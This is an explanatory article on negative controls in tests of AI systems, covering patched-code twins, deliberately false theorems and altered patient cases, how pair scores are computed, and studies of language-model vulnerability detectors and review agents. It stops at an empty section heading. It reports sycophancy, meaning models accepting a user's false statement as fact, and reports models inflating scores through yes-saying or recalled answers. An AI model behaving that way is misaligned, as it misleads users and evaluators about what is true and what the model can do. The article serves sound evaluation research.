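# Negative controls in AI capability evaluations: patched code, false theorems and altered patients

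## What a negative control is and why a skill test needs one

A negative control is a test item that does not contain what the test-taker is asked to find. Researchers who test AI systems, now mostly large language models (LLMs), use such items to check whether a system reports a find anyway. Some skill tests omit them. These tests present only programs with a security flaw, theorems with a proof, or patients with a particular disease, and count the system's successes. A detector that called every program vulnerable would get full marks on such a test, even though its answers would not help a user distinguish secure programs from vulnerable ones.

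A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash it or read private data. Developers fix it with a change to the code called a patch. A publicly known vulnerability usually gets a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number, in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) work through CVE-2016-10129, a vulnerability in libgit2, a library that gives other programs the core functions of the version-control system Git. In versions before 0.25.1, one function could report success while returning an empty result, and the function that called it used the result without checking whether it was empty.

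### The error rates

Suppose a detector examines 100 programs, 10 of them vulnerable, with these results (the counts are invented):

| | Vulnerable programs | Safe programs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a flaw | 8 | 9 |
| Detector reports nothing | 2 | 81 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real positives that the detector reports, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly reports, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real positives, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

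The detector that always answers "vulnerable" would reach a sensitivity of 100% on the same programs. Its false-positive rate would also be 100%, and its precision would be 10%, the base rate of vulnerable programs. Without the safe programs, the test would not reveal these failures. The false-positive rate would be zero divided by zero, and precision would be 100% for any detector that flagged at least one program.

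The invented base rate is higher than in real code. According to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), PrimeVul, a dataset of functions from real C and C++ projects, has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, a base rate of about 3%. At any given false-positive rate, a larger share of a detector's reports are false when flaws are rarer.

### Controls in the laboratory

The term "negative control" comes from experimental science. In *The controls that got out of control*, Schneider (2025) describes it as a part of the experiment that the tested variable should not affect, often because the researcher has withheld the treatment or a crucial component. The negative control provides a baseline, while a positive control uses a treatment already known to work and shows whether the experiment can detect an effect.

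*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a drug screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. Wells with no compound (the negative control) should show no inhibition, and wells with an antibiotic of known effect (the positive control) should show 100%. If either group gives a different result, the results for the new compounds may not be reliable. An AI benchmark made up entirely of known flaws lacks a negative control, like a drug screen with only the antibiotic wells.

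Some components of COVID-19 tests have behaved like the detector that always gives a positive result. These tests use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, and the usual negative control is plain water. *Performance Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 PCR Assays Developed by WHO Referral Laboratories* (Etievant, Bal and colleagues, 2020) compared tests from five referral laboratories and found two components that gave positive results for every specimen, including water. Both would have looked perfect if they had been tested only on infected samples. The study did not assess their sensitivity further.

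A failed control does not show why it failed. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated its first COVID-19 test kit, one component gave a false signal in 97% of the water-only reactions and another in 2%. The investigators had to sequence the reaction products to learn that a design flaw caused the first problem and contamination caused the second (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus … diagnostic panel*).

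### Four kinds of negative control for AI systems

Many of the negatives in AI testing are twins, meaning versions of a test item that differ only in the feature that decides the right answer. Four kinds of negative control matter here:

- Patched code. The system sees a function after developers have repaired the flaw in question. Such a patched twin can be very close to the original: in PrimeVul's pairs the two versions share at least 80% of their code, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025).
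- Safe lookalikes, which resemble a known kind of flaw but which nobody can exploit. A function might copy text into a space of fixed size, a classic source of trouble, after an earlier line has already rejected any text that is too long.
- Statements altered to be false. A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad calls for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, changed it to demand a proof that the polynomial has none.
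- Patient cases altered so that another diagnosis is right. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, keep most of a patient's story and replace only the details that tell one disease from its closest rival. In an invented pair of this type, a patient with chest pain and breathlessness has a fever and a productive cough in one version, and a swollen calf after a long flight in the other. Pneumonia gives way to a blood clot in the lung.

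"Negative" means something slightly different in each case. The altered patient, a counterfactual twin, is still ill and is a negative only for the original diagnosis. A patched function no longer has the target, the known flaw on which the item is scored, but it may well have other undiscovered flaws.

### What else could produce a high score

A system that flags 95 of 100 vulnerable programs may have the skill its score suggests. If so, its answer should change when the flaw is fixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies this expectation to pairs of vulnerable and patched programs. A model that works from the code itself should flag the vulnerable version and pass the patched one.

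A system could get the same score by habitually saying yes, in which case it would give the same answer to both versions of a task. The wording of a task can encourage this habit, since a request to prove a theorem implies that a proof exists. Petrov and colleagues call the resulting tendency to accept a user's incorrect statement as fact "sycophancy", and they found it in all ten models they tested.

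Reliance on surface cues is harder to spot. These cues are features that tend to accompany the right answer in the test data without deciding it, such as a risky-looking operation in code or a typical cluster of symptoms in a patient. Chen and colleagues argue that high scores on medical benchmarks may reflect such statistical shortcuts. They name the failure after the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one, and define it as getting the original case right and then giving the same, now wrong, diagnosis for the altered case. A close twin keeps nearly all the cues but changes the answer, so a system that relies on them gets the twin wrong. But a yes-sayer fails the twin in the same way. Ordinary safe code without suspicious features helps tell the two systems apart, because a yes-sayer will flag it too, while a system that relies on cues will mostly let it pass.

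The remaining possibility is that the model may be recalling the answer. Vulnerable functions, their CVE entries and their patches are all on the internet, and so are contest problems with their solutions. A model that remembers only that a function had a flaw will also flag the patched twin. But a model that has memorised both versions could pass without any analysis, as could one that remembers the original theorem and notices that the wording has changed. Twins are therefore weaker evidence against recall than against yes-saying, and test designers need other precautions. Petrov and colleagues, for example, took their problems from competitions held in 2025, after the training data for most leading models of the time had been collected.

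Negative controls are not enough on their own either, because a system that never reports anything passes all of them. Many designs therefore give credit for a pair only when both answers are right.

### Where the method came from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs to show that a language treats two sounds as distinct. The words "bat" and "pat", for example, differ in only one sound but have different meanings. Natural language processing researchers adapted the idea in several ways, and two papers from 2019 and 2020 describe the versions closest to the twins used today.

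Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones. The workers had to keep the text coherent and change only what was necessary. One edit changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A small neural network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing would get about 50%. This was partly because the models had learned to treat mentions of a film's genre as a sign of the reviewer's verdict.

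The same network also failed in the other direction. When trained only on revised reviews, it scored 89.1% on revised reviews but 62.5% on originals, so the revised texts had patterns of their own that did not carry over to the originals. Training on both sets brought the scores to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revisions. The revisions were made mainly to improve training in this way, hence the name "counterfactually augmented data", but they also served as a test. BERT, a larger language model of the period, lost less accuracy on the film reviews.

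*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends including twins in every test set. Given a test input *x* and a distance measure *d*, it defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs *x′* within a small distance of *x*, *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, typically chosen so that the right answer differs from the one for *x*. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. In practice the researchers relied on expert judgement of what counts as a small change instead of computing *d*. For a picture of two chow dogs face to face, they changed "dogs" to "cats" in the caption, which made a true description false.

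The researchers built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and the models did worse on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. To check whether the new items were simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest drop was on a reading test called Quoref, where the model had lost 15.1 points, so difficulty or noise may account for a fair part of the model's loss there, but it explains little of the loss on the other three.

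Gardner and colleagues also write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". They can show that a model has not learned a distinction, but passing them does not confirm that it has, because nobody can write out every possible neighbour of a test item.

### Two recent studies without negatives

Some tests published in 2026 still have no negatives. Lira and colleagues tested four models on vulnerabilities from a dataset called ReposVul, to learn whether a model detects a flaw more reliably when it is also given the functions that call the suspect function or the functions it calls. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so precision was 1.0 by construction, as they point out, and accuracy equaled recall. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall result, flagging 402 of 408 functions when it was given each one by itself, but a detector that always answered "vulnerable" would have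 flagged all 408.

The missing negatives also inflate the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With *P* fixed at 1, this becomes 2*R*/(1 + *R*), which is higher than *R* whenever a model misses some flaws but not all. When also given the called functions, GPT-4.1 Mini found 54% of the flaws and had an F1 of 0.70.

The study's main finding is harder to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4.1 Mini judged 237 functions both alone and with the functions they call. It flagged 73.8% in the first case and 54.0% in the second. Lira and colleagues suggest that the extra code is noise that degrades the model's reasoning. They may be right, but the model may also have just become less likely to flag any function, in which case it might have raised fewer false alarms too. Only a test that included safe functions could have distinguished the two explanations.

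The researchers do have some evidence that the models weren't just saying yes to everything. One of the team's practitioners read 986 of the models' explanations and found that 928 correctly named the type of flaw, its location and its root cause. A system that flagged code at random could not do this, but one that remembered the CVE entry could, and the researchers concede that they cannot rule out memorisation. Good explanations of real flaws also don't show what the models would have said about the repaired functions. ReposVul stores each function both before and after its patch, so the researchers could have tested the repaired versions, and the paper lists this omission among its limitations.

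Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, are just as open that their scores measure only recall, the share of real flaws found. Working at the rental company Airbnb, they tested AI agents on flaws that the company had confirmed and fixed in its own code. One set had 40 pull requests (proposed code changes) that had each introduced a flaw, and the other had 49 snapshots of the code from just before a fix. With the initial prompts, GPT-5.5 did best on the pull requests, at 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the snapshots, at 71.4%. The prompts told the agents to hold back doubtful findings, but the score had no penalty for false alarms, so an agent that listed every conceivable problem in every file would do well.

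They had good reason to leave out precision, because Airbnb's records contain only reported flaws, and a finding that matches no record may still be correct. But the records do give a before and after for each confirmed flaw, which must be present immediately before its fix and absent immediately after. A model looked at both versions of the code to check the study's snapshot labels, but the agents under test reviewed only the earlier version. On the nine snapshots where Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw, it reported an average of five other problems. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe these as real vulnerabilities, but the study did not measure whether they were. They suggest that assessing precision would require something like labelled findings on code with no known vulnerabilities, and leave that work to others.

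## Scoring a pair, and twins that are not clean

A detector can call each version of a function vulnerable or safe, so a vulnerable function and its patched twin have four possible results. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, the paper that introduced PrimeVul, named them as follows:

| Outcome | Answer on the vulnerable version | Answer on the patched version |
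|---|---|---|
| Correct (P-C) | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Both benign (P-B) | Safe | Safe |
| Reversed (P-R) | Safe | Vulnerable |

The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs with the first outcome. A detector that always gives the same answer has a pair-correct rate of zero.

### A worked example

If a model flags 90 of the vulnerable functions and 80 of the patched ones in 100 pairs (the counts are again invented), its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 80%. Its pair-correct rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on which pairs its errors fall in. The model clears only 20 patched functions, so it gets at most 20 pairs right. It also misses 10 vulnerable functions, and if it clears the patched twins of all 10, only 10 pairs are correct. If its answers on the two versions are independent, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.2,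 or 18%.

| | Fewest correct pairs | Independent answers | Most correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Both called vulnerable | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Both called safe | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The F1 score is 0.67 in all three columns. A detector that flagged all 200 functions would also get 0.67.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, and one of their results is similar to this example. GPT-5.2, since superseded, flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the patched ones. If its two answers in each pair had been independent, its pair-correct rate would have been about 15%. It got 11%, near the bottom of its possible range of 9% to 16%. For 64 of the 68 models, the two answers in a pair matched more often than independence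 predicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend on the text that the two versions share, which is nearly all of it. A real model with the totals in the example would therefore probably score below 18%.

The table also shows that the pair-correct rate is highest where the model reverses the most pairs. A coin toss would reverse 25% of pairs and get another 25% right, which is a higher pair-correct rate than 65 of the 68 models achieved. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed rate from the pair-correct rate and call the result the net score. It averages zero for any detector that flags functions at a fixed rate regardless of their content. When the model answers on every function, the net score equals recall minus the false-positive rate, which is why it is 10 points in every column above.

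Subtracting the reversed pairs can change which model looks better. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.7% of the pairs right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%. But Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of the pairs and Opus only 1.9%, so Qwen3-8B's net score is 9.5 points and Opus's is 15.8. For 37 of the 68 models, most of them small, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Scores instead of verdicts

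Some detectors also score how likely each function is to be vulnerable. This allows an easier test, in which the detector only has to score the vulnerable version higher than its twin. A detector that gives the vulnerable version 0.9 and its twin 0.8 passes this test, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would fail the pair because it would label both versions vulnerable.

*PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) uses a related measure, the mean confidence gap, which is the vulnerable version's score minus the patched version's, averaged over all pairs. Its detector is CodeBERT, a small code model, with extra training to separate the two versions of a function. On 432 pairs from the Linux kernel, the gap rose from 0.004 for ordinary CodeBERT to 0.184, and the pair-correct rate rose from 4.9% to 32.6%. Reversals also increased, from 1.4% to 12.0%, but the net score improved by about 17 points.

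An average gap doesn't quite measure ranking, because a few large differences can outweigh many small errors. If the vulnerable version scores 0.9 higher in one pair and 0.1 lower in four others, the average gap is +0.1 even though four of the five pairs are in the wrong order. Cichoń and Dmitruk count the correctly ordered pairs directly, where chance is 50%. A model that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can also be scored this way, by breaking each tie with a coin flip. The model in the worked example would get 55%.

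Ranking also has a weakness, because a model can rank a pair correctly without recognising the flaw. Many patches add a check, so the patched function was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, and a rule that always calls the shorter function vulnerable would rank all of those correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, on the numbers that models compute internally as they process a function. It typically ranked 78% of pairs of nearly equal length correctly, but only 55% of the 125 pairs where the patch had removed code. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that patches add, which is a narrower skill than recognising a flaw. A developer who wants to know whether a function is safe also has no patched twin to compare it with, so judging a function on its own is closer to the real task.

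### Patched code that still has flaws

All of these scores treat the patched version as safe, although it may have other flaws. If a detector correctly reports one of those flaws, the test counts the report as a false alarm.

*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) examined how often this happens. Its system, Phoenix, has three stages, each run by a language model. The first cuts a pair of functions down to the code that matters for the flaw. The second compares the two versions and uses the CVE description and the developer's note on the fix to write a rule that the patched version obeys and the vulnerable one breaks. The third checks each version separately against that rule. On PrimeVul's test pairs, Phoenix raised 97 false alarms on patched functions, and Wang and Huang judged that 17 of them pointed to genuine security concerns.

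They describe three cases in detail:

- In QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, Phoenix objected that a patched function did not check the length of some incoming data. A developer's comment in the same function lists detection of a buffer that is too short as work still to be done.
- In the multimedia package GPAC, a patch doubled the size of a temporary buffer. The function then copies the contents back to their original place without checking that they fit.
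- In TensorFlow Lite, which runs machine-learning models on small devices, a patch changed a size variable to a type that cannot hold negative numbers. A later check still looks for a negative size, so it can no longer catch the overflow it was meant to catch.

The 17 cases rest on the reading of the system's own developers, who did not demonstrate the flaws by running the programs. Even if all 17 are real, they change the result only modestly, from a false-positive rate of about 23% to about 19%. The share could be quite different for other detectors. Phoenix had a rule about one particular flaw to check, while a detector with no such hint might report all sorts of things, real or imaginary. (The hint also explains much of Phoenix's pair-correct rate of 64.4%. Without the written rule it was 19.9%.)

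Wang and Huang's other evidence comes from the labels themselves, so it doesn't depend on judging whether an alarm was justified. PrimeVul has two virtually identical copies of one function from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. One copy is labelled safe because developers had fixed CVE-2022-0717. The other is labelled vulnerable because it still had CVE-2022-1276. A detector that correctly flags both copies gets one right and one wrong, as does a detector that clears both. The researchers found ten cases in the test pairs where two pieces of code from one project were more than 75% similar but had opposite labels. In the five cases they list, the similarity is at least 97%. There may well be others, because such cases can be found only when somebody later discovers the second flaw and the test includes both versions.

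Running the programs does not solve this problem. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, 1,541 of the 5,705 pairs come from flaws that researchers had reproduced by running the code. If a proof-of-concept input crashes the old version but not the new one, that is good evidence that the patch worked against that input, but it is no evidence about flaws the input does not reach.

### Scoring only the target

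The usual reply is to ask a narrower question. A test designer knows which flaw the patch was supposed to remove, and can score the detector on that target alone. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, do this with a second language model as judge. The judge receives the detector's written analysis along with the CVE description, the developer's note and the patch itself. For patched code it chooses one of three grades:

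| Grade | Content of the analysis | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No vulnerability | Right |
| Unknown | One or more vulnerabilities, but none with the target's root cause | Right |
| Incorrect | The target is still present | Wrong |

The judge applies "incorrect" strictly. If the target was an access beyond the end of a buffer and the analysis reports the same type of error on a different line, the grade is "unknown". On the vulnerable version, the analysis counts as right only if it explains the target's root cause, and reporting some other flaw earns no credit.

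This second requirement removes much undeserved credit. In a sample of 400 answers on vulnerable code, the small model Qwen3-4B called the code vulnerable 138 times. Only 16 of those answers named the right type of flaw, and nine of the 16 gave an explanation unrelated to the real cause. Some others named the wrong type but explained the cause correctly. Altogether, about 15 of the 138 identified the target flaw, so a yes-or-no score would have overstated the model's recall roughly ninefold.

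The drawback is that a detector can invent any number of flaws in the patched version without penalty, as long as it doesn't report the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting precision is an upper bound. A detector that always reports flaws still scores badly on pairs, because the flaws it invents rarely match the target in the vulnerable version. But its score suggests that it misses flaws, when its real fault is that it raises too many false alarms.

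The open model gpt-oss-20b, which both research teams tested, shows how large the difference can be:

| Result for gpt-oss-20b | Plain verdict (Cichoń and Dmitruk) | Target only (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21% | 13% |
| Both vulnerable | 55% | 3% |
| Both safe | 15% | 82% |
| Reversed | 9% | 3% |

The model flagged 64% of the patched functions with plain verdicts, but its false-positive rate was about 5% with target-only scoring. The two teams used different pairs and prompts, and Li and colleagues also supplied surrounding code, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap. In the right-hand column, "both safe" means only that the model did not report the target in either version. It may have called both vulnerable for other reasons. The main results combine "correct" with "unknown", so a reader cannot tell how often that happened.

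Target-only scoring also depends on the judge. When the researchers checked 400 judgements by hand, they found that GPT-4.1 mini had wrongly accepted 59 answers, mostly because the answers named the right type of flaw and it overlooked their faulty reasoning. The judge they chose, GPT-OSS-120B, made one mistake. All 400 answers concerned vulnerable code, so the check did not test how well the judges distinguish "unknown" from "incorrect".

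### Functions without their callers

A narrower question does not help if the function alone lacks the information needed to answer it. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) inspected functions by hand and found that many are vulnerable only because of the context in which other code calls them, according to Cichoń and Dmitruk. Wang and Huang, citing the same work, report that over 90% of real vulnerabilities depend on context outside the function.

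Suppose a function puts a user's text straight into a database query. The function is safe if earlier code has already removed anything dangerous from the text. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to alter the query. A safe program and a vulnerable one could therefore contain the same function, and no label for the function alone would be right in both. The danger in the libgit2 flaw described earlier also came from the combination of two functions.

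Ding and colleagues found this problem when they audited existing datasets. They drew 50 supposedly vulnerable functions from each and had three people examine them. In VulnPatchPairs, an earlier collection of pairs, only 36% of the labels were correct. Another 24% were on functions that developers had changed as part of a security fix but that were not themselves vulnerable. Either the flaw was spread over several functions or the change only kept the code consistent with a repair made elsewhere. They designed PrimeVul's labelling to avoid such cases. One method labels a function vulnerable if it was the only one that a security fix changed, and a second uses CVE descriptions. The same kind of audit found that 86% of the first method's labels and 92% of the second's were correct.

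This makes low pair-correct rates harder to interpret. A model might clear both versions because it reasonably assumes that callers check their inputs, or flag both because it assumes that they don't. It could make either assumption and still understand the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well human experts would do on these pairs from the function alone, so this is unknown, and the best achievable score may be well below 100%. They suggest choosing pairs that a reader can decide from the function's text.

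The alternative is to give the model more of the program. Li and colleagues add the definitions a function relies on and the functions it calls, which makes the code nearly three times as long on average. But they leave out the functions that call the function, which are the ones that matter for Risse and colleagues' claim.

### Controls that are clean by construction

In some tests, the AI assesses a change to a program rather than the program itself, which makes a truly clean control possible. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave an AI agent the old and new versions of software packages from Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, and asked it to identify the security problem an update had fixed. If the two versions are identical, the right answer is that the update fixed nothing, because any undiscovered flaws the program may have are in both copies.

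The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, had only the compiled programs, with no source code, security notices or web access. Standard tools compared the two versions and ranked the functions that had changed, and the agent then examined the candidates. It found a relevant function in 10 of 20 real security updates. In six of the failures, the tools left the right function off the list, and in a seventh they did not give the agent the code around it. The other three failures were the agent's errors.

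There were also five controls, and the agent answered "unknown" to all of them, which David and Gervais count as correct rejections. Only two were byte-identical pairs. For these, the tools found no changed functions and gave the agent no candidates, so it could have raised a false alarm only by inventing a security fix based on the package's name. The other three were maintenance updates or rebuilds, with 20, 303 and 727 changed functions. They were a much better test of whether the agent would mistake an ordinary change for a security fix. But they are not guaranteed to be clean, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

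"Unknown" is also an ambiguous answer. The agent gave it for a real security update to the archive library libarchive, after correctly locating the changed code, because its tests had not confirmed a flaw. An agent that is cautious about naming a type of flaw will do well on controls partly because of that caution. There are also only five controls, so an agent with a 45% chance of raising a false alarm on each would still pass all five about one time in 20.

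## Vulnerable code and its patched twin

In 2024, tests with patched twins mostly involved small models that saw one function at a time. By autumn 2026, researchers were testing agents that could search a whole repository. These agents find many real flaws and can often explain them. It is less clear how often they raise false alarms after a flaw is patched, because the largest recent study does not measure this.

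### Small models in 2024

Risse and Böhme (2024) assembled VulnPatchPairs, the early collection in which most of the vulnerable labels proved wrong. Ding and colleagues cite it as evidence that models that read code mainly as text struggle to tell a function from its repaired version. Because so many labels were wrong, some of the models' apparent failures may be errors in the data. PrimeVul, whose labels are far more accurate, was a better test.

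The PrimeVul study fine-tuned five open code models, with between 60 million and 7 billion parameters, on labelled examples. The training examples came from the oldest 80% of the code, and the 564 test pairs came from the newest 10%. The best model, CodeGen2.5, labelled both versions correctly in 3.0% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.0%. Across the five models, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs ranged from −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so none could reliably distinguish vulnerable code from its patched version.

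All five models classified both versions as safe in at least 84% of pairs, the opposite of GPT-5.2's tendency in the previous section. This may be because only about one in 33 training functions was vulnerable. Ding and colleagues tested this by giving mistakes on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as much weight when they trained one of the models, UniXcoder. It then classified both versions as vulnerable in 18% to 26% of pairs, up from 12%. But with the cut-off set so that it flagged at most 0.5% of safe functions, it still missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones, so the training had made it more likely to flag functions without making it much better at distinguishing vulnerable ones from safe ones.

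Size didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better on the pairs than random guessing.

Poor data can also make a pair test too easy. When Ding and colleagues trained CodeGen2.5 on BigVul, an older dataset, the model got 41% of BigVul's pairs right but only 1.2% of PrimeVul's. Only about a quarter of BigVul's vulnerable labels are correct, and 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test set also appear in its training set. The model had probably learned BigVul's quirks.

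### General-purpose models on single functions

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 language models on a range of programming tasks, including vulnerability detection with PrimeVul. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy on that task, at 69.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 67.3%. GPT-3.5 had the lowest, at 45.8%. Models that were good at writing code were not always good at detecting vulnerabilities. o3-mini came second in code generation but got only 50.5% in vulnerability detection, well behind Gemma 3 27B at 62.0%.

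Gao and colleagues used PrimeVul's pairs as well as its ordinary functions, but overall accuracy does not show how often a model got both versions of a function right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the pairs alone. The ranking also depended on the wording of the prompt, with Claude 3.5 Haiku placing anywhere from 3rd to 18th across the code-review and vulnerability tasks.

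A model's training data may include a well-known flaw and its repair. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, reduced this risk with VentiVul, a collection of 100 flaws from Linux and 100 from the browser Chromium, all disclosed on or after 1 May 2025. They tested four open language models released before then and older detectors that they trained on earlier datasets. VentiVul has 263 pairs, plus unrelated functions from the same files, with 13,326 functions in total.

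LineVul, one of the older detectors, almost always answered "vulnerable" when trained on the Devign dataset. It flagged every vulnerable function, which would be a perfect score if only the flaws found were counted. But it also flagged all but about 190 of the roughly 13,000 other functions, and it got no pairs right.

The language models were more selective, but none judged both versions correctly in even 6% of pairs, whatever the prompt. Mistral Small did best, with a few worked examples in its prompt. It flagged at least one vulnerable function for 46% of the flaws but judged only 5.75% of pairs correctly.

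These results come from a fairly weak setup. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Lu and Lagaisse turned off the thinking mode of the only model they describe as having one. The models had to answer with only a label in a fixed format, even when the prompt listed points to consider step by step, so they could not write out an analysis before deciding.

### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

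In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (February 2026) asked ten models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether code was vulnerable and to explain the cause of any flaw. They used 114 vulnerable pieces of code and their patched twins. The models also saw the functions that the code calls, up to three levels of the functions that call it, and the relevant data types. This partly answers the objection that a function alone may not contain enough information. Experts had checked the root cause of each flaw, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's explanation matched it. GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on about 95% of a sample of 400 answers.

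The three models named above had detection F1 scores of about 60% to 65%. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every sample would have had an F1 score of 67%. Across all ten models and two prompts, 2,394 of 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The same three models scored lower still, between about 29% and 50%, on what Lu and colleagues call reasoning F1, which also takes the explanation into account. A model gets credit for flagging vulnerable code only if it names the right cause. The rule is more lenient on patched code, where an alarm doesn't count as an error if the explanation leaves out the repaired flaw or recognises the fix. The small model Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but explained fewer than 10% correctly.

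In one of their examples, a text-copying call made a function read past the end of a piece of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but it identified a different call as the cause and described the faulty one as good practice. A developer who followed this advice would probably have left the flaw in place.

The judge rejected the reasoning behind 30.3% of the correct verdicts. This figure includes some correct "safe" verdicts on patched code, so it isn't purely a rate of misdiagnosed flaws. Every model reasoned correctly about both twins in fewer than 30% of pairs. If this rate is a share of all pairs, the failures include pairs in which the model never identified the flaw. The rate then doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model which identifies a flaw fails to understand the repair more than 70% of the time.

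They also rewrote the surface of 100 short artificial programs without changing the flaw, for instance by renaming variables and inserting code that does nothing. Unlike a patch, these edits don't change the right answer, but reasoning F1 fell by an average of 26.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69% to 23%. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, the average fall was 14.5 points. The models therefore overreacted to these edits, although they had reacted too little to patches.

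### Agents that review whole changes

Developers usually ask for a review of a proposed change, which may touch many files. Yang, Yang and colleagues built SecPRBench for this task in autumn 2026 and described it in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026). The benchmark has 265 cases from nine widely used projects, including Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each case starts with a real change that introduced a flaw. Earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly made their vulnerable changes by undoing all or part of a later fix, so the change centred on the lines the fix had repaired.

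The agent gets the change and the developer's note, and it can search the whole repository. It gets no project history, web access or description of the flaw. Each case has a patched twin, which combines the original change with the later repair.

Security notices usually name the fix and not the change that caused the problem, so an AI agent traced each flaw back through the project's history. Such tracing is unreliable. To check it, the researchers ran the same proof-of-concept input on three versions of the program:

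| Version | Required result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Target failure absent | The flaw was not already there |
| After the change | Target failure present | The change introduced the flaw |
| With the repair added | Target failure absent | The repair removed it |

Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases. People decided the other 48, in which running the program was not enough. In one Firefox case, two parts of the program could use the same piece of text at the same time. The test run reached the relevant code without any error, and only a comparison with the fix revealed what was missing. In seven cases, the change was a failed repair of a flaw that already existed.

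The patched companions may differ from the vulnerable code by more than the repair. The researchers ran the original change with only the repair added, but the agents searched the repository as it stood when developers made the real fix, which may include other changes made since the original one.

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the reports. It first wrote three to six conditions that distinguished the target flaw from similar ones, then checked whether any finding met them and whether the flaw was present in the code under review. A finding that pointed to the right place without correctly explaining the flaw earned no credit. Opus was also one of the agents under test, but replacing an older judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Opus changed only seven of the 265 verdicts on Opus's own reports, four in its favour and three against.

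| Agent's model | Targets found | Change in mean number of findings after the repair | Companions with at least one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | −4% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | −14% | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | −6% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | −13% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | −6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | −31% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | −28% | 63.4% |
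| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | +11% | 75.8% |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant. Together the eight agents found 242 of the 265 targets. Their average recall was 73% on memory-handling errors and 52% on logic errors.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw, but the judge decided it was a different problem. In one case, a change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left the program using memory that it might already have released. GLM 5.3 noticed where the memory belonged, but concluded that the program would merely fail to release it. This would have counted as a success if the agent had only needed to name the right file.

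### The zero on repaired changes

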